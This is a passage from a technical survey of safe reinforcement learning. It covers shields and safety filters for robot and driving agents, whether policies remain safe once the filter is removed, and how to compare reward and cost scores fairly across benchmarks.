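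The strict informed shield recovered less than half the difference between 698 and 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to a corridor that could lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent may not learn which move causes the crash. The penalty is also the same for a 2% risk as for a certain collision, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous a corridor is.

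This was not visible in the training scores. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unprotected one because the shield was preventing their crashes. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield needs to keep using it.

### Removing the layer gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) give two reasons to eventually remove the shield. It may be too cautious, for example when some of the states it forbids are unfortunate but not dangerous. A trained policy is also easier to analyse formally without it.

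They trained agents on six grid-based tasks in which the agent can't observe its exact situation, such as reaching an exit while avoiding robots that are often out of sight. The shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. They then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability $p$ that fell slowly from 1 to 0. In both cases the agent kept learning.

The example of the drop shows why gradual removal can work. Suppose that falling costs 100, stopping earns 0, and $p$ has fallen to 0.95. "Forward" now leads to a fall one time in 20, so its value is

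$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (-100) = -5$$

"Stop" is now clearly better, and the agent can learn this from a few falls while the shield still prevents most of them.

The next table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
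| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After sudden removal of the shield, the agents violated the constraint in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, compared with 63% of all episodes for agents that never had a shield. Gradual removal prevented nearly all of these violations.

Even when the shield was removed all at once, agents ended up safer than those that never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Carr and colleagues' agents could still learn from their mistakes after losing the shield, whereas the Snake policies were already fixed. The grid tasks were also so hard that agents without a shield often failed to learn them at all. In one task, a random policy without a shield reached the goal about 1% of the time.

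Even when the veto layer is removed gradually, the agent still has to learn from real violations. Twenty-seven violations would matter little in a simulator but could be unacceptable for a physical robot.

### A guarantee for running without interventions

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that, under certain conditions, a policy trained with a veto layer will be safe without it. Their method, SAILR, vetoes an action when its estimated risk is too far above that of a backup policy $\mu$. The backup policy then guides the robot to safety, but the learning algorithm receives data in which the episode ended with a reward of −1.

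All ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a vetoed proposal is worth less than any permitted one. At the drop, "forward" is worth −1 and "stop" is worth at least 0 if the policy can avoid vetoes from then on.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy running without the layer. Write $F$ for a policy's probability of failure, discounted so that later failures count for less, and $J$ for its discounted return. The guarantee has two parts:

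$$F(\hat\pi) \le F(\mu) + \varepsilon$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible return in the altered environment, where every veto ends the episode. $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger the layer.

The first line means the trained policy is nearly as safe as the backup, and the second limits how much return it loses. If $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can reach 100. A comparison policy that would trigger the layer with probability 5% could then earn up to $10 + \varepsilon$ more than the trained policy.

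The proof requires the veto rule to belong to a class that Wagener and colleagues call admissible, and it assumes that failure is permanent and earns no further reward. The backup policy has to be safe only from the starting state, and it doesn't need to be good at the task.

A small $\varepsilon$ is the hardest condition to meet. To add at most one percentage point to the failure probability, the learner has to come within 0.01 of the best return, on a scale that runs up to 100. Experimenters can rarely verify that a neural network is that close to optimal. Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 500 counts only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, as much as an immediate one, so a policy that always failed at step 500 would have $F = 0.007$.

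Wagener and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks, SAILR produced policies that performed well and ran safely without interventions, with far fewer violations during training than standard methods. These results are a better reason to use the method than the size of the bound.

### Copying the filter into the policy

Another approach is to teach the policy what the filter would do in dangerous states. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, apply this to teams of simulated robots that cross a shared space. Their filter is a projection layer that corrects all the robots' actions together. The filter is used only in training, and the robots later act on their own observations.

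They identify two problems with simply removing the filter. The first is that vetoed proposals get false value estimates, which they avoid by training with implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL estimates values only for executed actions, all of which had passed through the filter. The second is that the robots lack experience of near-collisions because the filter prevents them.

*Distillation* supplies that experience artificially. The training program makes up a situation in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other, then computes how the filter would correct a simple controller that heads for the goal. It trains the policy to output the corrected action. At the drop, this would mean placing an imaginary robot at the edge and training the policy to stop there, so no actual robot has to go near the edge.

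The table shows how often episodes included a collision once the filter was removed. All the policies trained with three robots and four obstacles, and the last column shows their results with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
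| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

The SAC robots collided in nearly every episode but still reached all their goals, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the collisions. IQL removed most of the collisions among three robots, which suggests that false values were the larger problem there. IQL didn't help with 16 robots, because the training data contained no crowds.

Distillation alone was the safest option with 16 robots, but it only imitates a corrected simple controller and has no reward signal to help it do better than that controller. It reached 92.6% of goals, compared with 99.6% for the combined method. With 16 robots, the collision rate ranged from 1.3% to 36% depending on the balance between reward and distillation. None of those settings led to collisions with three robots, so a test under training conditions couldn't have shown which policies would be safe in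 a crowd.

In the main experiments, the distilled policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. Each setting had only 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1%. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7.3% and 8.3% of episodes in the two hardest settings, usually because they passed too close to an obstacle in a narrow gap. The policies with local observations tended to wait instead.

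Gadipudi and colleagues also tested a method that penalises vetoed proposals instead of using distillation. In tests with several robots that control their acceleration, robots trained this way collided in 23% to 67% of episodes without the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, they reached at most 13% of goals even when the filter was on. The penalty made the robots overly cautious but still unsafe, probably because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something.

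### How much the distillation error matters

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how a distilled policy's mistakes affect its safety. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from an obstacle beyond a safety margin $\rho$. The filter allows the robot to approach at a speed of at most $\alpha h$, so it has to slow down as it gets closer. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the unfiltered policy exceeds this speed. For robots that set their velocity directly, each time step of length $\Delta t$ satisfies

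$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t$$

If $\nu$ never exceeds some value $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long the episode lasts. Small errors don't add up, because a robot inside the margin is supposed to back out, and to do so faster the deeper it is. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 3 per second and the margin $\rho$ around obstacles was 7.5 cm, so a robot can't hit an obstacle if it never exceeds the allowed speed by 0.225 m/s or more.

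A trained network has no such firm limit on its errors, so Gadipudi and colleagues derive a probability as well. If the made-up situations cover those that the robots actually meet, the chance of having hit a given obstacle at any one step is at most

$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

where $C$ measures how good the coverage is, with lower values being better. For one of their policies, the typical error was 0.05 m/s and $C$ was at most 0.83, which gives a bound of about 4% per step. Adding this up over an episode of 1,000 steps gives a number far above 1, so it guarantees nothing about the whole episode. The measured collision rate was 0.7% of episodes. The theory explains why reducing the distillation error makes a policy safer, but the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the tests.

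The guarantee is even weaker for robots that control their acceleration, as in the table above, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements. They also flew small drones using the policies without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other.

### Why rare interventions don't prove independence

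It is tempting to skip the on/off test when the layer hardly ever intervenes. But an intervention rate of 0.1% still means one veto per 1,000-step episode on average. If vetoes occur independently, the share of episodes with at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each of those vetoes prevents a fatal mistake, an agent that never fails with the layer on would fail in 63% of episodes with it off. The intervention rate would have to be about 0.001% to bring that share down to 1%.

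The share of episodes with at least one veto is more informative than the veto rate per step, because vetoes often come in bursts, for instance when a robot keeps pushing against the same boundary. If 0.1% of steps are vetoed, 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each contain 1,000 vetoes. If these come in bursts of 100, with one burst per affected episode, they affect only ten episodes, or 1%. In an episode without vetoes, removing the layer would have changed nothing, because every executed action was the policy's own. Removal can therefore raise the failure rate by at most the share of episodes with a veto, provided the test conditions stay the same.

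But a low share doesn't show the policy is safe. In 3D docking, the penalised agents triggered their layer about once in 1,000 episodes, but they exceeded the speed limit on about one step per episode with the layer off. Since removing the layer changed almost nothing, they were probably speeding just as often with it on, by amounts the layer didn't correct.

A veto layer can also intervene often on an agent that barely needs it. Hamilton and colleagues added a projection layer to 2D docking agents that had trained without one but with a penalty for speeding. The layer intervened on 135 steps of an average 794-step episode. Without it, the agents docked about as often and sped on only about one step per episode, so nearly all the interventions were unnecessary.

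### The case for keeping the layer on

Some researchers would object that the on/off condition tests a system that nobody intends to use. *Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, recommends training the filter first, then training the policy behind it and deploying the two as a unit. Policy training can then focus on the task. A single policy that has to learn both the task and safety often ends up too timid or too reckless, and an opponent can exploit either weakness.

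The work supports this with a theorem about two-player games. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only its own. If both players restrict themselves to safe strategies, an equilibrium of the game played through perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game. This is because a perfect filter lets safe strategies through unchanged, so a player with a better safe strategy in the original game could have used it in the filtered game too.

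The theorem requires perfect filters and doesn't cover an opponent willing to take unsafe actions. In simulated games between four-legged robots, the learned filters were imperfect, but the method still had a higher win rate than eight other safe learning methods. The results in Snake also support always keeping the shield on. With it on, the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, so the large differences between them without it wouldn't matter to someone who always used it.

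### When permanent pairing is not enough

The argument for pairing holds as long as the layer is working whenever the policy is, and the layer's picture of the world remains correct. Suppose instead that the layer is unavailable in a fraction $q$ of episodes. The overall failure rate is

$$(1-q)\,f_{\text{on}} + q\,f_{\text{off}}$$

where $f_{\text{on}}$ and $f_{\text{off}}$ are the failure rates with the layer on and off. With $q = 0.001$ and no failures when the layer is on, a policy that collides in 98.3% of unprotected episodes has an overall rate of about 1 in 1,000. One that collides in 8% has a rate of 1 in 12,500. A designer who needs fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 episodes could use the second policy but not the first.

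This calculation may be too optimistic, because outages needn't be random. In the multi-robot study, the time needed to compute the joint correction grew from 0.3 milliseconds with three robots to 16.9 with 20, and the filter needs every robot's state and proposed action. The shield for Snake has no upper limit on its computing time. Such layers are most likely to be late in crowded or complicated situations, where the policy may need them most. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their shield only where the agent can wait for the answer. An outage then only causes a delay, but a car at full speed can't safely wait.

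A veto layer can fail while running normally if the environment changes. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against forbidden states stays valid if its model includes every transition that can happen, even if its probabilities are wrong. If the model includes gusts that push a drone one cell sideways, the shield stays valid when those gusts become more common. It loses its guarantee if a stronger wind can push the drone two cells, because the model doesn't include that transition. A policy that avoids danger by itself may then provide some protection, although it also learned under the old conditions.

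Sometimes the layer can't be deployed with the policy. It may rely on planning that is too slow for the robot's own computer, or on information available only in the laboratory, such as the exact positions of all the other robots. In those cases the policy will actually run in the on/off condition, so the results from that condition matter more than any score with the layer on.

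## How can the scores be compared fairly?

A car that never moves never reaches a goal, but it also breaks no constraints and triggers no vetoes. Its mean cost, tail cost and intervention rate are all zero, and switching off its veto layer changes nothing. A fair comparison has to reveal this failure, even in an agent that stays still only some of the time.

### Agents that do little

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found signs that an apparent safety gain came from passive driving. They trained cars with PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In half the runs, they added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The bonus grew when the scene resembled descriptions of good driving.

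The hard setting has the densest traffic and the largest map. Each method had ten seeds there, with 50 test episodes per seed. Cost exceeded 100, four times the limit, in 31.6% of the baseline's episodes and 19.4% of those with the bonus. But 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's. With the bonus, these low-return episodes were concentrated in two of the ten training runs, and the cars in them probably did very little.

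None of these episodes can have a cost above 100, so they automatically lower the new method's rate. Without them, the rates are 27.2% and 33.3%, and the gap shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 6.1. This correction is rough, because a car may stand still in traffic where it would otherwise have crashed.

The average return didn't reveal the problem. Over all 36 runs in the three settings, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995, so the runs with lower cost also had higher return. But in the hard setting, returns averaged −653 for the baseline and −468 for the new method, and a parked car would beat both with a return near zero. In each setting, the method with the higher average cost lost between 4 and 5.5 points of return for each extra unit of cost, which suggests that crashes dominated the return. So the two scores probably measured almost the same thing, and neither showed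 how far the car had driven.

Measuring progress directly avoids this. In the same study, race cars had to follow a walled track divided into seven stages, and no car completed a single stage in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.991 with net progress, although much of that correlation came from two of the methods. A lower cost on this track mostly meant the car had moved less, so Tetteh and Fleming don't count it as evidence of safer driving.

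A benchmark can also make inaction unsafe. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine planning and control tasks from industry. In one, the agent decides where to build power plants, and failing to meet demand for electricity counts as a cost, so an agent that builds nothing breaks the constraint. In two production-scheduling tasks, the cost includes a penalty for the difference between the action the agent proposed and the feasible one that the simulator carried out. The cost score in those two tasks therefore reflects corrections, unlike the cost score in Safety Gym.

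### Four ways to combine reward and cost

The most common rule puts the constraint first and compares reward only among agents that meet it. Safety Gym ranks agents this way, Tomilin and colleagues count wins this way, and *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of camera-based tasks, uses the same rule. A stationary agent easily meets the limit and normally loses on reward. But if every active agent exceeds the limit, the stationary agent wins because no other agent meets it.

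A Pareto comparison applies Safety Gym's dominance test to reward and average cost, without setting a cost limit, and discards every agent that another one dominates. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) provides data for such a comparison, with results for its own algorithm and ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds each. Each SB-TRPO update aims for a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to raise reward as well.

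On the hardest Goal task with the Point robot, eight of the 11 algorithms are undominated, meaning that no other algorithm does better on average reward or average cost without doing worse on the other. They range from CUP, with a reward of 7.2 and a cost of 110, to C-TRPO, with a reward of −2.5 and a cost of 8.7. A Pareto comparison removes clearly inferior agents, but it can't remove a stationary agent with zero cost unless another agent also has zero cost and earns more reward.

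A third approach divides achievement by harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues judged their recovery method by its number of task successes per violation. They report that it traded the two off 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot. A ratio suits their setting because a violation ends the episode, so both quantities are simple counts. But a ratio doesn't show scale, since ten successes with one violation give the same result as 1,000 successes with 100 violations.

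The ratio of reward to cost becomes unstable when violations are rare. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, CUP had a reward of 1,400 and a cost of 0.43, for a ratio of about 3,300. C-TRPO had a reward of only 4.2, but its cost was 0.0000078, so its ratio was about 540,000. CPO had no recorded cost, so its ratio is undefined.

Dividing reward by cost has another problem, because the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to their pendulum's reward on every step, which raised the highest possible return from 0 to 1,000. Agents that complete the episode still rank in the same order by return, but their reward-to-cost ratios all change. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a ratio, but switches off the recovery policy before measuring so that the ratio describes the task policy alone.

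The fourth approach scores each episode before averaging. Wagner and colleagues define two measures over $N$ episodes, where episode $i$ has return $R_i$ and cost $C_i$:

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

Safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. If a car earns 10 in each of 60 episodes without a violation and 15 in each of 40 episodes with one, its mean return is 12, its safety probability is 0.6 and its safe reward is 6. A parked car has a safety probability of 1 but a safe reward of 0, so reporting both scores makes it clear that the car avoids violations but earns no reward.

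Safe reward equals the safety probability multiplied by the average return of the clean episodes, so an agent can make up for poor safety with high reward. On the Point robot's Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest safe reward, 2.2, although only 34% of its episodes were clean. SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6, and 68% of its episodes were clean. Wagner and colleagues therefore highlight the best safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%.

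When returns are negative, a violation raises the score by replacing a negative value with zero. C-TRPO had an average reward of −2.5 on this task but a safe reward of −2.2, so its violations improved its score. Both measures also treat one minor collision the same as a long series of crashes.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the safe goal count, which counts the goals an agent reaches while keeping its cost within a budget. This count can't be negative, and it stays comparable when a new layout makes the safe route longer, whereas the reward may change.

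The next table applies several rules to the Point robot's Goal results.

| Rule | Winner | Reward | Cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 |
| Lowest cost | C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 |
| Highest reward with cost up to 25 | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 |
| Highest reward with cost up to 15 | RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Highest safe reward | FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 |

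The five rules give five different winners from the same training runs, so an experimenter who picks the rule after seeing the results can make almost any of these algorithms look best. Experimenters should choose the rule in advance, based on the application. Safety probability matters most if one collision could injure someone, but a limit on average cost may be enough if violations only cause wear. Some of the winning margins are also small compared with the variation between seeds. FOCOPS's safe reward, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.2, twice its lead over SB-TRPO.

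SB-TRPO had a safety probability of 0.99 on a task where the car circles inside a boundary, but only 0.66 to 0.79 on the four Push and Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment, and a veto layer is one such safeguard.

### Sensitivity to the cost limit

Changing the cost limit used in training can reorder agents as easily as changing the rule. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian for 5 million steps with a limit of 2 and again with a limit of 25. The table gives the return and final cost for each limit.

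| Robot and task | Limit 2 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| Point, Goal level 2 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| Point, Push level 1 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| Point, Button level 1 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
| Doggo, Goal level 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| Ant, Goal level 1 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

Latyshev and colleagues write that the version with a limit of 2 did worse on both reward and safety. Their figures support this for reward, which was lower on six tasks and zero either way on the seventh. The safety results are mixed, with a higher cost on three tasks and a lower cost on four. The stricter version met its limit only with Doggo and Ant, which earned almost no reward, and far exceeded it on the other five tasks.

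A nearly safe policy can earn almost the full reward on the first task in the table, but PPO-Lagrangian failed to find one, so the constraint itself doesn't explain the lost reward. Latyshev and colleagues' method, which plans ahead with a learned model, earned 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, while an unconstrained agent earned 27.5 at a cost of 52.3.

Using the same limit on every task doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) set a limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All four methods had returns below 2 on Push and below 3 on Button, which were too low to tell the methods apart. The paper concludes that limits should fit the difficulty of each task.

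Wagner and colleagues object to a positive limit where a violation would be catastrophic, because they think it turns a safety requirement into a setting to tune. They therefore trained every rival algorithm with a limit of zero, which hurt some of them. When they retrained C-TRPO with a limit of 15 on the Point robot's Goal task, its safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 0.88 to 0.66, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 0.68. On a swimming task, however, the same change lowered C-TRPO's safety probability from 0.97 to 0.01, because a limit of 15 allows a little speeding in every episode and C-TRPO learned to speed.

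Testing several settings is more informative than testing a single limit. Wagner and colleagues varied SB-TRPO's safety setting from 0.6 to 0.9, and the results fell roughly on a straight line from high reward to high safety. An experimenter can likewise vary the threshold for a veto, then compare the return that different veto layers allow at the same measured level of safety.

### Flaws in published comparisons

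Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published results with the original code and found that several comparisons unfairly favoured the safe method. After they corrected these comparisons, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

Some experimenters changed the starting states for the safe agents only, so the ordinary agents had to learn from a wider and harder range. Others let the simulation continue after an accident that no real vehicle could survive, so the unprotected baseline also had to learn what to do after a crash, which the protected agent never faced. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the episode at the accident. But if most rewards are negative, an agent can then raise its return by crashing early. To prevent this, they added 5 to the pendulum's reward.

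A third flaw is tuning the new method but leaving the baseline at its default settings. In the race-car experiments, the baseline's settings changed which method looked safer. Tetteh and Fleming's method had a cost above 100 in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with different training settings and 2.5% for one with matching settings. The matched baseline had only two seeds, so Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from either comparison.

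Their logs also show why return should exclude anything added for training. Two versions of CPO recorded returns of 21.6 and 63.9, but without the CLIP bonus the returns differed by less than 0.1. A penalty for vetoes also distorts training returns, by lowering them.

The ranking of methods can also change with the averaging period. The matched PPO-Lagrangian baseline had an average cost of 20.9 in the final stage of training, the lowest of three methods without CLIP, but 41.4 over the last ten stages, the highest of the three.

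Finally, Hamilton and colleagues object that many studies show results from a single seed, and they cite earlier work that recommends at least five. Three seeds per method are too few for a basic significance test that reshuffles runs between two methods. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

Running more test episodes doesn't make up for a lack of seeds. In MetaDrive's hard setting, the baseline's ten policies exceeded a cost of 100 in 14% to 60% of their episodes. The standard error of the average is about 4 percentage points when calculated from the ten policies, but would be about 2 if all 500 episodes were independent. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a second group with the same settings as their new method, and its rate was 8.2 points higher than the first group's, a difference about two-thirds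 as large as the 12.2-point improvement they had measured.

Hamilton and colleagues avoid most of these problems in their own experiments by running ten seeds and using the same starting states and established settings for all agents.

### A minimum report

No benchmark discussed so far asks for everything a reader needs to judge a veto layer. The following list is a synthesis of the measurements above, not an established standard:

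- return and a direct measure of progress, compared with named baselines
- how often the layer intervenes and how large its corrections are
- how many unsafe proposals it misses and how many safe ones it changes
- average cost, cost during training and cost in the worst episodes
- results for all four combinations of layer on and off in training and deployment
- the numbers of seeds and episodes, the spread between seeds, and how the experimenter chose the veto threshold

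In an invented example, a car drives to goals among hazards, and its veto layer uses a constraint critic. Each condition has 300 test episodes of 1,000 steps for each of ten seeds.

| Agent | Return | Goals per episode | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off/off | 25 | 12 | 50 | 140 |
| Off/on | 15 | 7 | 6 | 52 |
| On/on | 21 | 10 | 4 | 38 |
| On/off | 22 | 10 | 70 | 210 |
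| Hand-written safe controller | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining entries describe the on/on condition.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps with an intervention | 2.9% |
| Average size of a correction | 0.5, where the largest possible is 2.83 |
| Unsafe proposals | 1% of steps, of which the layer misses 5% |
| Safe proposals changed | 2% |
| Cost rate during training | 0.012 |
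| Impacts faster than 1 m/s | None in 3,000 episodes |
| Range across seeds | Return 17 to 23, mean cost 1 to 9 |
| Veto threshold | 0.2, chosen on separate episodes |
| Results at a threshold of 0.1 | Return 17, mean cost 2 |
| Results at a threshold of 0.3 | Return 23, mean cost 11 |

The protected car's return is 21, compared with 25 for the unprotected car, but the unprotected car earns some of its reward by driving through hazards. The hand-written controller shows that a safe policy can earn at least 18. The protected car earns 3 more than that, though some of the difference may come from its remaining violations. Training with the layer works better than adding the same layer after training, which gives a return of only 15.

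The mean cost of 4 is far below the usual limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes accounts for 3.8 of that 4. Training had 12 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 4 for the final policy. No fast impacts occurred, which puts their average rate across the ten policies below about 0.1% of episodes. Anyone who deploys one of those policies has only its own 300 episodes as evidence, so the bound rises to 1%.

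Without its layer, the car reaches as many goals as before, but its cost rises from 4 to 70. That is worse than the cost of 50 for a car that never had a layer, so this policy should not run without the layer.

About two in three interventions change a proposal that was already safe. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would remove some of them, but it would add only 2 points of return and nearly triple the cost. A more accurate critic would probably help more.
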